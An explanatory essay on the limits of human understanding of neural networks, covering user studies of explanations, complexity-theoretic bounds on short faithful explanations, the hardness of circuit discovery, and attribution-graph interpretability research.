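Some explanations of neural networks that classify photographs use concepts instead of measurements. To explain why a network labelled a photograph "bedroom", such a method might add up positive scores for a bed and a lamp and negative scores for other objects. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues note in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* that some methods use as many as 1,197 concepts, and they tested how people coped with far fewer.

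The 125 participants, recruited from an online marketplace, looked at photographs and ticked the concepts each one contained, using a list of 8, 16 or 32. They then predicted which of four scenes the network would choose. A comparison group saw ten example photographs for each scene instead of concepts.

| Explanation | Median time per photograph | Concepts present that people recognised | Correct predictions of the network's choice |
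|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 72% | 65% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61% | 63% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 57% | 64% |
| Example photographs | 11.6 seconds | – | 60% |

People missed more concepts when they had more to look for. They also spent less time on each, about 1.4 seconds with 32 concepts and 2.2 seconds with eight, so some people may have been rushing. Yet their predictions hardly changed, and were only slightly better than those of people who had seen examples.

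The computer added up the scores as participants ticked the boxes, and the researchers based the figures for the three concept groups on those totals. Because nobody had to combine the concepts in their head, the experiment does not show that people can reason about 32 concepts as easily as eight. It is better evidence about how carefully people work through a checklist.

In a second task, participants saw how an explanation's accuracy changed with the number of concepts and chose the version they preferred. Of these participants, 28% chose eight concepts, 33% chose 16, 21% chose 32 and 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use no more than 32 concepts. That is a reasonable limit on what casual users will tolerate, though the study offered nothing between 32 and 64. It is not a limit on what people can understand, and the researchers accept that a developer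 looking for a fault might tolerate more.

### Reading an explanation and remembering it

Counting concepts or weights is a crude way to measure an explanation, because some are harder to take in than others. Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020), in *COGAM*, proposed a measure of cognitive load, the mental effort a task requires, for explanations in the form of graphs. Each graph shows how one feature, such as the size of a house, affects the predicted price. They assumed that readers divide a curve wherever it changes direction, so that

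visual chunks in a curve = turning points + 1.

A curve that rises, falls and rises again therefore counts as three chunks. To calibrate the measure, the researchers timed 305 people as they studied explanations with various numbers of curves, straight lines and bars. Explanations with more graphs took longer to read, and a straight line took longer than a bar showing the same information. The fitted formula accounted for about a third of the variation in the logarithm of reading time.

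The evidence for counting turning points is weaker. Explanations with more curves nearly always had proportionally more turning points, so the study could not separate the two effects well. When the formula included both, it gave the number of turning points a negative weight, which would mean that an extra turning point made a set of curves slightly quicker to read. The number of curves looks like a safer guide to reading time.

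In the main study, 398 people each memorized one of three explanations of the same house prices. One version used a curve for each feature, one used only bars, and one was a mixture. People took longest to read the full set of curves and were worst at redrawing it from memory. But when they could see the explanation again, those with the full set were the most accurate at predicting how a change in one feature would change the price, and those with only bars were the least accurate. Some struggled with the multiplication that the bars required, while a reader can take the answer straight from a curve.

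So the explanation that was hardest to hold in mind was the best one to use. Having it in view helped because each feature had a separate effect, which people could look up without considering the others. They could not do this if the causes interacted.

*Rules or Weights?* (2026), a more recent experiment, also separates reading an explanation from remembering it. Its 340 participants made predictions about the quality of wines and whether mushrooms were edible, in 27,600 trials altogether. Rules were harder to recall than to read, which made people significantly less accurate at predicting the model's output. Weights did not have this disadvantage. Designers should therefore test explanations under the conditions in which people will use them, since rules that work well on a screen may not help someone who has to remember them.

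### Professionals who settle for a plausible answer

Most of these participants were members of the public, but in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) studied 119 people who had worked with machine learning for an average of more than three years. They wanted to find out whether these professionals showed bounded rationality, Herbert Simon's term for reasoning within the limits of one's time, information and mental capacity. People who reason this way often stop at the first answer that seems good enough.

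The professionals answered five multiple-choice questions about a model that used census data to predict whether people had high incomes. One group received no ready-made explanations and had to analyse the model themselves, with hints and some code. The other four groups used popular interpretability tools, which display how much each feature contributed to a prediction. Two of these tools showed fixed charts, and two let people explore the model interactively.

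| | Average time on the questions | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 20 minutes | 59% |
| Fixed charts | 4 to 5 minutes | 42–44% |
| Interactive tools | 3 to 5 minutes | 41–42% |

Two of the five options in each question counted as correct, so random guessing would have scored 40% on average. People with the tools did barely better, but their choices were not random. They often picked a wrong answer that fitted the most obvious feature of a chart or a common belief about who earns more. The interactive tools took more effort than the charts without improving the answers, and greater experience with machine learning did not seem to prevent these mistakes.

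The tools seem to have made people stop too soon, but the experiment cannot show that this is why they did worse. The group without a tool also wrote more code, read more documentation and had less confidence in their answers, any of which might have made them more careful. A follow-up experiment could test this by giving everyone a tool and requiring half of them to spend 20 minutes with it.

People may also trust a model more simply because it comes with an explanation. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study of more than 1,500 people by Bansal and colleagues, in which those who received explanations were more likely to accept an AI system's decisions, even wrong ones.

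### Correct explanations and untrained readers

A small explanation is of little value if it is wrong, but a correct explanation does not guarantee understanding either. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) used artificial signals with a known classification rule, so the researchers could control how correct each explanation was. More correct explanations did not necessarily make people better at predicting what the model would do. People can also be confident in interpretations that are often wrong. In *See What I Mean?* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), 455 people interpreted coloured maps showing which parts of an image had influenced a neural network. Their accuracy averaged 51%, and their confidence averaged 73%.

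*People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) argues that a model should be simple in terms of the concepts people use, which is different from requiring little computation. This fits Lage and colleagues' finding that unfamiliar concepts slowed people down much more than extra lines did. Recent work therefore refines the earlier results without overturning them. But the new experiments with wines, mushrooms, artificial signals and images provide little evidence about explanations of large language models, which may need far more concepts.

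The models in most of these studies were also unusually easy to understand one feature at a time. The apartment prices, photograph scores and house-price graphs all came from adding separate effects. The results therefore show the effect of increasing the number of parts, but don't cover the harder case where many parts interact.

Training is likely to have the opposite effect. The people who answered questions about aliens faced at most 18 of them, apart from practice, and each alien had its own rules, so they had no chance to turn the rules into chunks. Even the machine-learning professionals were new to the model, and those with tools spent less than five minutes on it. The experiments are good evidence of what people can do with an unfamiliar explanation in a short time, but much weaker evidence of what someone could learn by studying one model for a year.

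These experiments may even overestimate what the general public can do. Of the 1,858 people who attempted their main study, Abdul and colleagues kept only the 398 who passed a test of reading graphs. In the experiments on feeding or treating aliens, the analysis included fewer than half of the people who signed up. Some of the people left out were no doubt careless, but others may have found the explanations too hard.

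Long training studies are expensive, so some researchers simulate the users instead. *CoAX* (2026) describes a computer model of how people remember and apply explanations, compares it with human reasoning, and then uses it to generate hypotheses about the effects of more training or more complex explanations. Only experiments with people can confirm those hypotheses. A simple experiment would teach participants the same named concepts over several days, then test whether each new concept still took them an extra six seconds.

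## Mathematical limits on short, faithful explanations

The people in those experiments used existing explanations. For most large neural networks, nobody knows whether a faithful explanation short enough for a person to grasp exists. Mathematicians cannot yet settle this for a particular network, but they can show how few of all possible systems have short explanations, and how hard it can be to find one when it exists.

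### The length of a description

The description length of a system is the number of bits needed to describe what it does in a chosen language. A table for the lamp with ten randomly wired switches takes 1,024 bits, one for each setting. Other systems have descriptions far shorter than their tables. Suppose a lamp has 20 switches and lights whenever an odd number of them are on. Its table has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 entries, but the rule fits in one sentence.

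The Kolmogorov complexity of a function, written *K*, is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that computes it. (A function here is anything that gives a definite output for each input.) *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) uses two standard facts about *K*. First, switching to another programming language changes *K* by at most a fixed number of bits, because a program of fixed length can translate between the two languages. Second, there is no general method for calculating *K*. Finding a short program shows that *K* is no greater than that program's length, but failing to find one is little evidence that none exists.

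A text from which a reader could work out every output of a system must contain at least roughly *K* bits. But a short description may still be hard to use. The rules of chess fit on a page, yet nobody can play the queen-and-rook ending by working through every consequence of them. *K* also doesn't measure the number of variables a person has to consider together. All 20 switches interact in the odd-number lamp, but anyone can predict it by counting.

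### Why most functions have no short explanation

A lamp with 20 switches has 1,048,576 settings. Each setting can leave the lamp on or off, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible lamps.

Now allow explanations of up to 16,000 bits, which is about a page of text at eight bits per character. The number of different explanations is at most

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^16,000 = 2^16,001 − 1.

An explanation can describe only one lamp exactly, so the share of lamps with an exact explanation of this length is less than

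2^16,001 ÷ 2^1,048,576 = 2^−1,032,575.

That is about the chance of tossing a coin every second for 12 days and getting heads every time. Better notation does not help, because every language fixed in advance has the same number of texts of a given length.

People might accept an explanation that is occasionally wrong. If it can be wrong for up to 1% of settings, one text can serve for many similar lamps. The number of lamps that differ from a given one in at most a fraction *e* of settings is no more than 2 to the power *H*(*e*) × 1,048,576, where

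*H*(*e*) = −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*).

For *e* = 0.01, *H* is about 0.081, so each text covers at most about 2^84,718 lamps. Most lamps therefore still need about

1,048,576 − 84,718 ≈ 964,000 bits.

Tolerating 1% of errors shortens the explanation by only 8%, from about 65 pages to 60.

Allowing more errors shortens the explanation further. Rao's proof shows that, for nearly all functions of this type, an explanation must be longer than about 18% of the table to bring the error rate below a quarter. For 20 switches that is about 189,000 bits, which is still nearly 12 pages. Rao claims that the explanation must be almost as long as the table, but this is too strong. Someone could list the right answers for the first 60% of settings, guess "off" for the rest, and be wrong about 20% of the time for most functions.

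### Trained networks prefer simple functions

The counting argument applies to a lamp chosen at random, but engineers train neural networks on data that contain patterns and keep the networks that do well on new examples. If a coin toss had decided each correct output, no amount of training would help a network predict the outputs it had not seen.

Networks also seem to be biased towards simple functions before training. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) reported that the functions a small network produced most often with random weights were simple. But the researchers could not easily vary this bias, so they could not show that it explains why networks perform well.

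Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) found a way to vary it in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* They studied networks with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. Seven inputs have 2⁷ = 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. They drew random weights for a ten-layer network 100 million times and recorded the function it computed each time. Since nobody can calculate *K*, they estimated each function's complexity from how far a compression method could shorten its list of 128 outputs.

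The chance of getting a particular function of complexity *K* fell roughly in proportion to 2^−*K*, while the number of such functions grows roughly as 2^*K*. The two effects nearly cancelled, so the network was about as likely to compute a simple function as a complicated one. If all functions had been equally likely, it would almost never have computed a simple one.

Next, the team trained networks on 64 of the 128 combinations and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any 64 examples perfectly, and a learner that picked one of these at random did no better than guessing. The networks did much better when the function they had to learn was simple. Drawing the starting weights from a wider range weakened their bias toward simple functions, and networks that started this way made significantly more mistakes on simple functions. Both kinds of network did badly on very complex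 functions.

The evidence is strong for small networks, because the team changed the preference and saw the effect on learning. The published version, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025), concludes that the preference exactly offsets the growing number of complex functions. *Binarized neural networks converge toward algorithmic simplicity* (Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) reports support for a related idea, that learning is a form of compression.

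The implications for large language models are much less clear. A preference for simple functions does not make complicated data simple. For example, a network that can name the capital of every country must contain that information in some form, and no rule generates the list. A large model may therefore be far simpler than its billions of weights suggest and still need an explanation many thousands of pages long.

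A network can also compute a simple function in a complicated way, and a faithful explanation has to match how the network works as well as what it does. *K* can be a very poor guide here. A page of code may be enough to train a small network on computer-generated examples, and anyone who runs it with the same random numbers will get the same weights. That page is a complete and very short description of the network, but it explains almost nothing about what the weights do.

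In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that trained networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract. They acknowledge that interpretability research cannot succeed without a further conjecture, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism.

### Rao's complexity gap theorem

Rao's main theorem applies to any AI system, trained or random. He treats the system as a function *f*, and an explanation as another function *g* that imitates *f* and is simple enough for people to interpret. "Simple enough" means that *K*(*g*) is below some threshold. The complexity gap theorem states that if

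*K*(*g*) < *K*(*f*) − *c*,

where *c* is a constant that depends only on the programming language, then there is at least one input for which *f* and *g* give different outputs.

To prove this, suppose *g* gave the same output as *f* for every input. They would then be the same function, and the shortest program for *g* would also compute *f*. So *K*(*f*) could not be greater than *K*(*g*), which contradicts the assumption that it is.

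The theorem guarantees only one disagreement. A network might follow the odd-number rule for 20 switches except at 100 settings scattered at random. An exact description would need well over a thousand extra bits to identify those exceptions. The one-sentence rule leaves them out and is still right for more than 99.99% of settings.

Whether the exceptions matter depends on how often they come up. *The Explainability Trilemma*, a blog post about Rao's paper, describes a hypothetical system for reading retinal scans whose simple explanation fails only for combinations of measurements that no real eye could produce, so a doctor could safely ignore these failures. But according to the post, the same explanation may fail if the hospital starts seeing a different group of patients, or if somebody deliberately looks for inputs on which it is wrong.

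The theorem compares an explanation's length with *K*(*f*), the length of the shortest program that produces the same outputs, rather than with the network's size. A network with a billion weights might produce outputs that a short program could also produce. In that case, an exact explanation of its behaviour can be much shorter than the list of its weights.

Explanations can be shorter still if they only have to cover inputs similar to one particular case. Suppose a system's output changes by at most *L* per unit of distance between inputs, and the user will accept an error of *δ*. A single number is then accurate enough for every input within *δ*/*L* of that case. Rao also considers covering all possible inputs this way, by dividing them into small regions with one number each. If every input runs from 0 to 1, *L* is 1 and *δ* is 0.1, then five regions are enough for a system with one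 input, but a system with ten inputs needs 16¹⁰, or about a trillion. The method needs so many because it assumes nothing except smoothness, and many smooth functions have much shorter descriptions. The measurements that make up real inputs also tend not to vary independently. If 1,000 measurements vary in only about ten independent ways, the number of regions grows with the tenth power of the precision instead of the thousandth.

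Rao draws the political conclusion that no system of regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret, and negligible error. The theorem does not support this, because the argument requires the error to become serious as the gap between the system's complexity and the explanation's grows, and the minimum error in Rao's proof does not depend on the size of the gap. For a yes-or-no system, it could be a single wrong answer among a million inputs. A regulator who demands a short explanation that is right in every case may well be demanding something impossible, but an explanation that is right 99% of the time may still be possible. The theorem does not establish whether it is for any real system.

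The threshold for people is also hard to determine. Rao describes *K* as the minimal cognitive resources needed to understand a function, but offers no measurements of people. Working memory limits how many parts a person can consider at once, but not how many bits they can learn over several years. A doctor's training, for example, contains far more than 16,000 bits. The theorem shows that an exact account of a complicated system has to be long. This is a serious problem for a user with two minutes, but a smaller one for a specialist who can study the account in well-organised stages.

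### Short explanations that are hard to find

Even when a short explanation exists, people may never find it. Suppose a lamp has 20 switches, and a small program uses a cipher to scramble their settings with a secret key of 128 binary digits. The lamp lights if the scrambled result starts with a 1. The program and the key describe the lamp's behavior completely and could fit on a few pages. But if the cipher is good, someone without the key will see no pattern in when the lamp lights, and the 2¹²⁸ possible keys are far too many to try.

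To an outsider, this lamp looks the same as one wired by tossing coins. The coin-tossed lamp almost certainly has no short explanation, while the cipher lamp has one that an outsider has no practical way to find. A bigger working memory would not help with either lamp, and a hint from the builder would help only with the cipher lamp. Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory’s 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023) describes meta-complexity, a field in which researchers study, among other things, how hard it is to spot hidden patterns in data that appear random.

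Neural networks can pose a similar problem, even though every weight can be inspected. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied the search for circuits, small groups of units that account for some of a network's behaviour. They call a circuit sufficient if, with the other units removed, it gives the same output as the whole network.

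A computer can easily test one proposed circuit on one input by running it, but there are too many candidates to test them all. A network with 1,000 units contains about 2.6 × 10²³ groups of ten. At a million tests per second, testing every group would take more than eight billion years, so researchers need a shortcut.

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method can solve it in polynomial time, meaning that the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For many problems, nobody has found such a method, even though a solution can be checked quickly. Axios' *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026) gives the example of a Sudoku puzzle, which can be painstaking to solve but takes seconds to check. The hardest problems of this type are called NP-complete. A polynomial-time method for any one of them would provide one for all of them. Whether such a method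 exists is the P versus NP question, which was still open in late November 2026.

Adolfi and colleagues proved where various questions about circuits stand.

| Question about a network | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Do some *u* or fewer units suffice to give its output for one particular input? | NP-complete |
| Do some *u* or fewer units suffice for every possible input? | Harder still, on standard assumptions |
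| Can removing *u* or fewer units change its output for one input? | NP-complete |
| How many sufficient circuits of limited size are there for one input? | At least as hard as counting the solutions of any NP-complete problem |
| Which units respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another? | Tractable |
| Which circuit suffices for one input and contains at least one unit it cannot do without? | Tractable |

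The second question is harder because even checking an answer is difficult. A network with 100 yes-or-no inputs has 2¹⁰⁰ possible input combinations, and a proposed circuit has to match the network on every one. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why some circuits look faithful on the inputs researchers test but fail on others.

Adolfi and colleagues found that, unless standard assumptions are false, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a circuit even close to the smallest sufficient one, under any of the five definitions of "close" they considered. Restricting the search to shallow networks or small circuits does not help. *Complexity-theoretic limits on ANN reverse-engineering (2024)* presents similar results as a challenge to the belief that full access to a network makes it easy to work out how it functions.

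The last question in the table is much easier to answer because it asks for less. The whole network gives the right output, and a network with no units usually does not. So if we remove the units one at a time, in any order, at some point removing a single unit must turn a working circuit into a broken one. A computer can find such a point by repeatedly halving the list of units, which takes about 20 tests for a million units. The circuit just before that point is sufficient, and removing the next unit breaks it, but the rest of the circuit may include thousands of units that contribute nothing. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that a popular automated method, which removes components one by one when doing so has little effect, succeeds largely because it solves this easier problem.

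Calling a question "intractable" here does not mean that a computer must try nearly every combination to answer it. The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 25-year-old hypothesis that certain hard problems require nearly that much work. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* explains that OpenAI's method, announced in October 2026 with a proof that the company checked using the computer program Lean, is faster than exponential but still not polynomial. The method therefore leaves P versus NP open and does not make any of the intractable questions in the table tractable.

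The results also concern the worst case. Unless P equals NP, no efficient method works for every network, but training might produce networks whose circuits are unusually easy to find. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility, though they argue that the experimental evidence so far is against it. They also point out that computers often solve NP-complete problems well in practice, and that researchers could translate some questions about circuits into a form that existing programs can handle. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability (2026)* instead seeks automated circuit-finding methods with provable guarantees.

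Finding the smallest circuit would not complete the explanation, because someone would still have to say what its units do. The smallest circuit could also have 10,000 units, far too many for a person to grasp.

### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Even when researchers find a short explanation, a different one may fit equally well. An explanation of how a network works consists of a procedure that the network is thought to follow and a claim about where in the network each step happens. More than one combination of these can fit even a tiny network.

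Suppose a network has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 when the inputs differ. The first of its two internal units is 1 if at least one input is 1, and the second is 1 only if both are. The output is 1 if the first unit minus the second is greater than ½.

One explanation is that the internal units compute two separate facts, whether at least one input is on and whether both are, and the output unit combines them. Another is that the internal units already compute whether the inputs differ. In this explanation, the difference between the two units' values encodes the answer, and the output unit only reads it.

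Researchers often test such explanations by running the network on two inputs and transplanting part of its internal state from one run to the other. The explanation passes if it correctly predicts the new output. To test the first explanation, they transplant the value of one unit. To test the second, they transplant the difference between the units and leave their sum unchanged. Both explanations pass for all 16 combinations of two runs.

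Either explanation is enough for someone who only wants to predict the output. But the two differ on which part of the network makes the comparison, and these tests cannot show which is correct. In both tests, the transplants sometimes force the units into states that never occur in normal use, so this problem does not favour either explanation.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) cites research showing that many procedures can match the same network. Tests for a match depend on a map that specifies how the network's activations represent the steps of the procedure. In the small example, the maps use only a single unit or a simple difference. The paper proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, researchers can match any network perfectly to any procedure if they allow maps of any complexity.

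One of those assumptions is that different inputs produce different activations. A sufficiently complicated map can then identify the input from the activations and do the remaining computation itself. The experiments support this. With complicated maps, untrained networks with random weights scored over 80% on the test.

Restricting the maps to linear ones prevents this, but a network may not store its information linearly. Researchers may miss what the network is doing if the limit is too strict, but if they loosen it too much, they can find any procedure they like. A fair comparison between explanations therefore has to count the length of the map as well as the procedure, because a one-line procedure may need an enormous map.

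### Measuring an explanation by the length of a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes a stricter test. If researchers know how a network works, they should be able to prove, without trying every input, that it performs well, and the proof should get shorter as they learn more.

Researchers trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average. There are 64⁴ possible lists, or about 16.8 million, so a computer could check them all.

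The networks' method had two steps. A transformer has a mechanism, also called attention, that sets how much weight each item in its input gets. These networks first gave each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number smaller by one, then copied the numbers in proportion to their weights. In a list with one 50 and three 49s, for example, the 50 gets slightly more than half of the total weight. The order of the numbers made almost no difference.

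The team wrote 102 computer-assisted proofs, which used this explanation to varying degrees. Each proof guarantees a minimum accuracy. The table compares three of them, and the last column shows how long the calculation would take at one operation per second.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Time by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every list | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 4.5 million years |
| Treat the network's main parts separately | 2²⁵ | 95% | 1 year |
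| Use the full explanation | 2²¹ | 70% | 24 days |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. It checks only lists with at most three different numbers and uses the worst results among these to cover all other lists. The third proof is 16 times shorter than the second but guarantees a much lower accuracy, although the networks' actual accuracy is unchanged.

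The guarantee falls because the explanation is not completely faithful. It leaves out small irregularities in the weights, and a proof has to assume that these do the most damage possible. Suppose 100 irregularities each shift a result by 1, up or down. If their directions are random, they will mostly cancel, leaving a total shift of about 10. Someone who does not know how they combine has to allow for a shift of 100. Gross and colleagues identify this build-up of patternless errors as a key obstacle to using the method on larger networks. The guarantee also depends heavily on how well the proof handles these errors. One cruder version of the third proof took about as many operations but guaranteed only 35%.

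Across all the proofs, shorter ones tended to rely on more knowledge of how the networks worked, and more faithful explanations seemed to give better guarantees for a given proof length. Proof length is therefore a useful measure of how much of a network an explanation accounts for. It can also be used to detect explanations that merely sound good, since an explanation that does not match the weights will not shorten the proof much without ruining the guarantee.

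It does not measure how well a person understands the network. A person can hold the two-step explanation in mind, but even the shortest of these three proofs has about two million operations, which a computer carries out. Finding the explanation also took skilled researchers, although the network only picks the largest of four numbers.

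## Whether people can understand a large neural network from its internal workings

A large language model may have 100 billion weights of 16 bits each. Someone who took them in at 10 bits per second, the estimated speed of deliberate human thought, would need

100,000,000,000 × 16 ÷ 10 = 160 billion seconds,

or about 5,000 years without sleep.

This calculation shows only that an explanation has to be much shorter than the list of weights. Explanations of nearly everything people understand leave out most of the detail, as an explanation of a kettle leaves out the position of every water molecule. A person who memorized all the weights would still not understand the network, just as a chess player who memorized Thompson's table of moves would not know why any of them was right. Whether a short explanation exists depends on how the network is organized.

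### Which steps matter

A process is epistemically opaque to someone who does not, or cannot, know its relevant steps. The philosopher Paul Humphreys wrote about processes with too many steps for people to know, and he thought that deep neural networks were opaque to people. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti, 2026) quotes his stronger definition, in which the person's own nature makes it impossible to know all the steps. Engineers choose a network's layout, but the computer constructs the internal representations during training, and scientists often cannot translate these into their own concepts. For example, a network that sorts medical images may rely on a non-medical detail encoded in them, and scientists find such shortcuts hard to anticipate.

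Whether a large network is opaque to people depends on which of its steps count as "relevant". If every multiplication is relevant, then all large networks are opaque, but so is a large company's payroll program. The company's accountants still understand the program, because everyone's pay is calculated in the same few steps. If only the coarse steps are relevant, a network is opaque only if it has no coarse steps that people can find. Ratti disputes Humphreys's pessimism on other grounds, arguing that scientists keep control over parts of machine-learning research that Humphreys neglects. That may be right, but controlling a project is different from understanding the network at its centre.

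People can have access to every step of a system's workings and still not find the important ones. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied popular neuroscience methods to a classic computer chip that engineers already understood at every level. Jonas and Kording disabled the chip's transistors one at a time while it ran video games, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Some transistors were essential to only one game, but they performed simple operations, such as adding, that any program might use, so it would have been a mistake to call them the transistors for that game. According to *A dynamical perspective*, an article on gene activity, the neuroscience methods never produced a satisfying explanation of how the chip worked.

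People designed the chip, so an explanation that people could grasp certainly existed. The failure of a set of methods to explain a network is therefore weak evidence that no explanation exists. The experiment is also a reason to be cautious about naming part of a network after the one ability that disappears when that part is removed.

### How researchers build an attribution graph

Single units are hard to use in an explanation because many respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The standard theory, known as superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has units, so it must spread each concept over many units. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activity that often stand for something recognisable, such as the word "digital" or the state of Texas. They then try to work out how features interact in circuits.

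*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studies a network's internal workings. A transformer has attention layers, which move information between words, and other layers that process the information at each word. The team trains a second network to imitate the output of the processing layers, and the training penalises this substitute for using many of its features at once. The largest substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at a time.

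The substitute is a rough copy. In tests with a smaller, 18-layer model, the best substitute's next word matched the original's in only half of the cases. The team therefore adjusts the substitute for each prompt (the text given to the model) by adding correction terms, called error nodes, to make up the difference, and by copying the original model's attention patterns. The adjusted substitute gives exactly the same output as the original for that prompt, but nobody can interpret the error nodes, and the attention patterns remain unexplained.

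The next step is to calculate how much each feature contributes to every other. If a source feature *s* has activation *a* and its connection to a target feature *t* has strength *w*, then

contribution of *s* to *t* = *a* × *w*.

A feature with an activation of 2 contributes 3 to a target it connects to with a strength of 1.5. If the only other contribution is −1, the target receives a total of 2 and becomes active if its threshold is below 2. An attribution graph is a diagram of these contributions for one prompt, from the words of the prompt to the output.

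Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. A program removes the parts with the least influence on the output. Researchers then read examples of text that activate each remaining feature, label the feature, and group features that do similar jobs. Finally, they suppress some features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph. This step is essential because the substitute model could produce the right output by a different method from the original.

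### How a model completed an acronym

In one case, the team gave the 18-layer model the words "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it continued with "DAG". The three main paths in the simplified graph begin at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word strengthen features for saying its first letter in the right position, and these strengthen features for saying "DAG". Other features respond to being inside an acronym that already starts with N.

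The team grouped the features by hand. For instance, three features responded to "digital" in different contexts or with different capitalisation, but only the word's first letter, D, mattered here, so the team put them in one box in the diagram. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate this step but found no method that was good enough.

Published pruning figures are available for a different acronym prompt. The completeness score is roughly the share of the graph's important influences that the features left after pruning account for.

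| Parts left in the graph | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (the usual setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Nobody can hold 55 parts in mind, so readers rely heavily on the hand-made boxes. In the acronym example, a reader can follow one word's path at a time and then see how the three paths join. But the simplified diagrams leave out parts that the team considers necessary but boring, such as features that detect that a prompt is about arithmetic. The team chose not to measure how much of the computation these final diagrams capture, but it is presumably less than the scores in the table suggest.

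When the researchers suppressed the features for each word, the features for its letter weakened too, as the graph predicted. The word "National" seemed to have hardly any influence in the graph. The team suspects that it mainly affects where the model directs its attention, which the method does not explain.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. They report that when the method works, a trained reader can spot key mechanisms in a graph in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one or two hours, though tests can take longer. The graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even the successes captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic also says in its plain-language summary that the method misses most of the computation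 even for short, simple prompts.

A person can hold in mind a simplified account of why a model gave one answer to one prompt, but this falls far short of explaining the whole model. The connections between features that apply to every prompt are mostly much harder to interpret, partly because millions of features are all connected to one another to some degree, including pairs that are never active together.

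### The state of the research in late 2026

Researchers have since filled some of the gaps and applied the method to other kinds of model. The 2025 graphs were of little use when the important computation happened in attention. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model predicts "Sally". The graph showed that the earlier "Sally" led to this prediction, but not that it did so because it followed "Aunt". *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

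*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extended the approach to a model that handles pictures as well as text, though human experts still had to derive the final circuit from the graph. *DifFRACT* (2026) applied it to image generators. Tracing a graph took a computer an average of 46 minutes for one generator and 23 minutes for another. The predicted influence of features had typical correlations of 0.64 and 0.57, respectively, with the effect of removing those features, so the graphs were informative but often wrong about details.

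A July 2026 Anthropic paper found that Claude has a small set of representations it can report on and reason with, alongside a much larger volume of automatic processing, according to a summary relayed by RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*. This resembles what psychologists say about people. If so, a model's explanation of itself may leave out the processing that produced its answer, much as shoppers may explain their choice of stockings without mentioning what influenced it.

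Other researchers had lowered their aims. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer neural networks to working more directly on safety problems. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes some of the disappointments behind this change. Teams that mapped the features of the same model got different results, and a feature that seemed to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text.

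In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued the opposite in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, claiming that researchers misread the main evidence for superposition. The most famous example was a unit in an early image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata says it responds to a V shape they share. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* adds that fox faces and V-shaped flames also activate the unit, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. If many units are like this, researchers can study them directly, without training a substitute.

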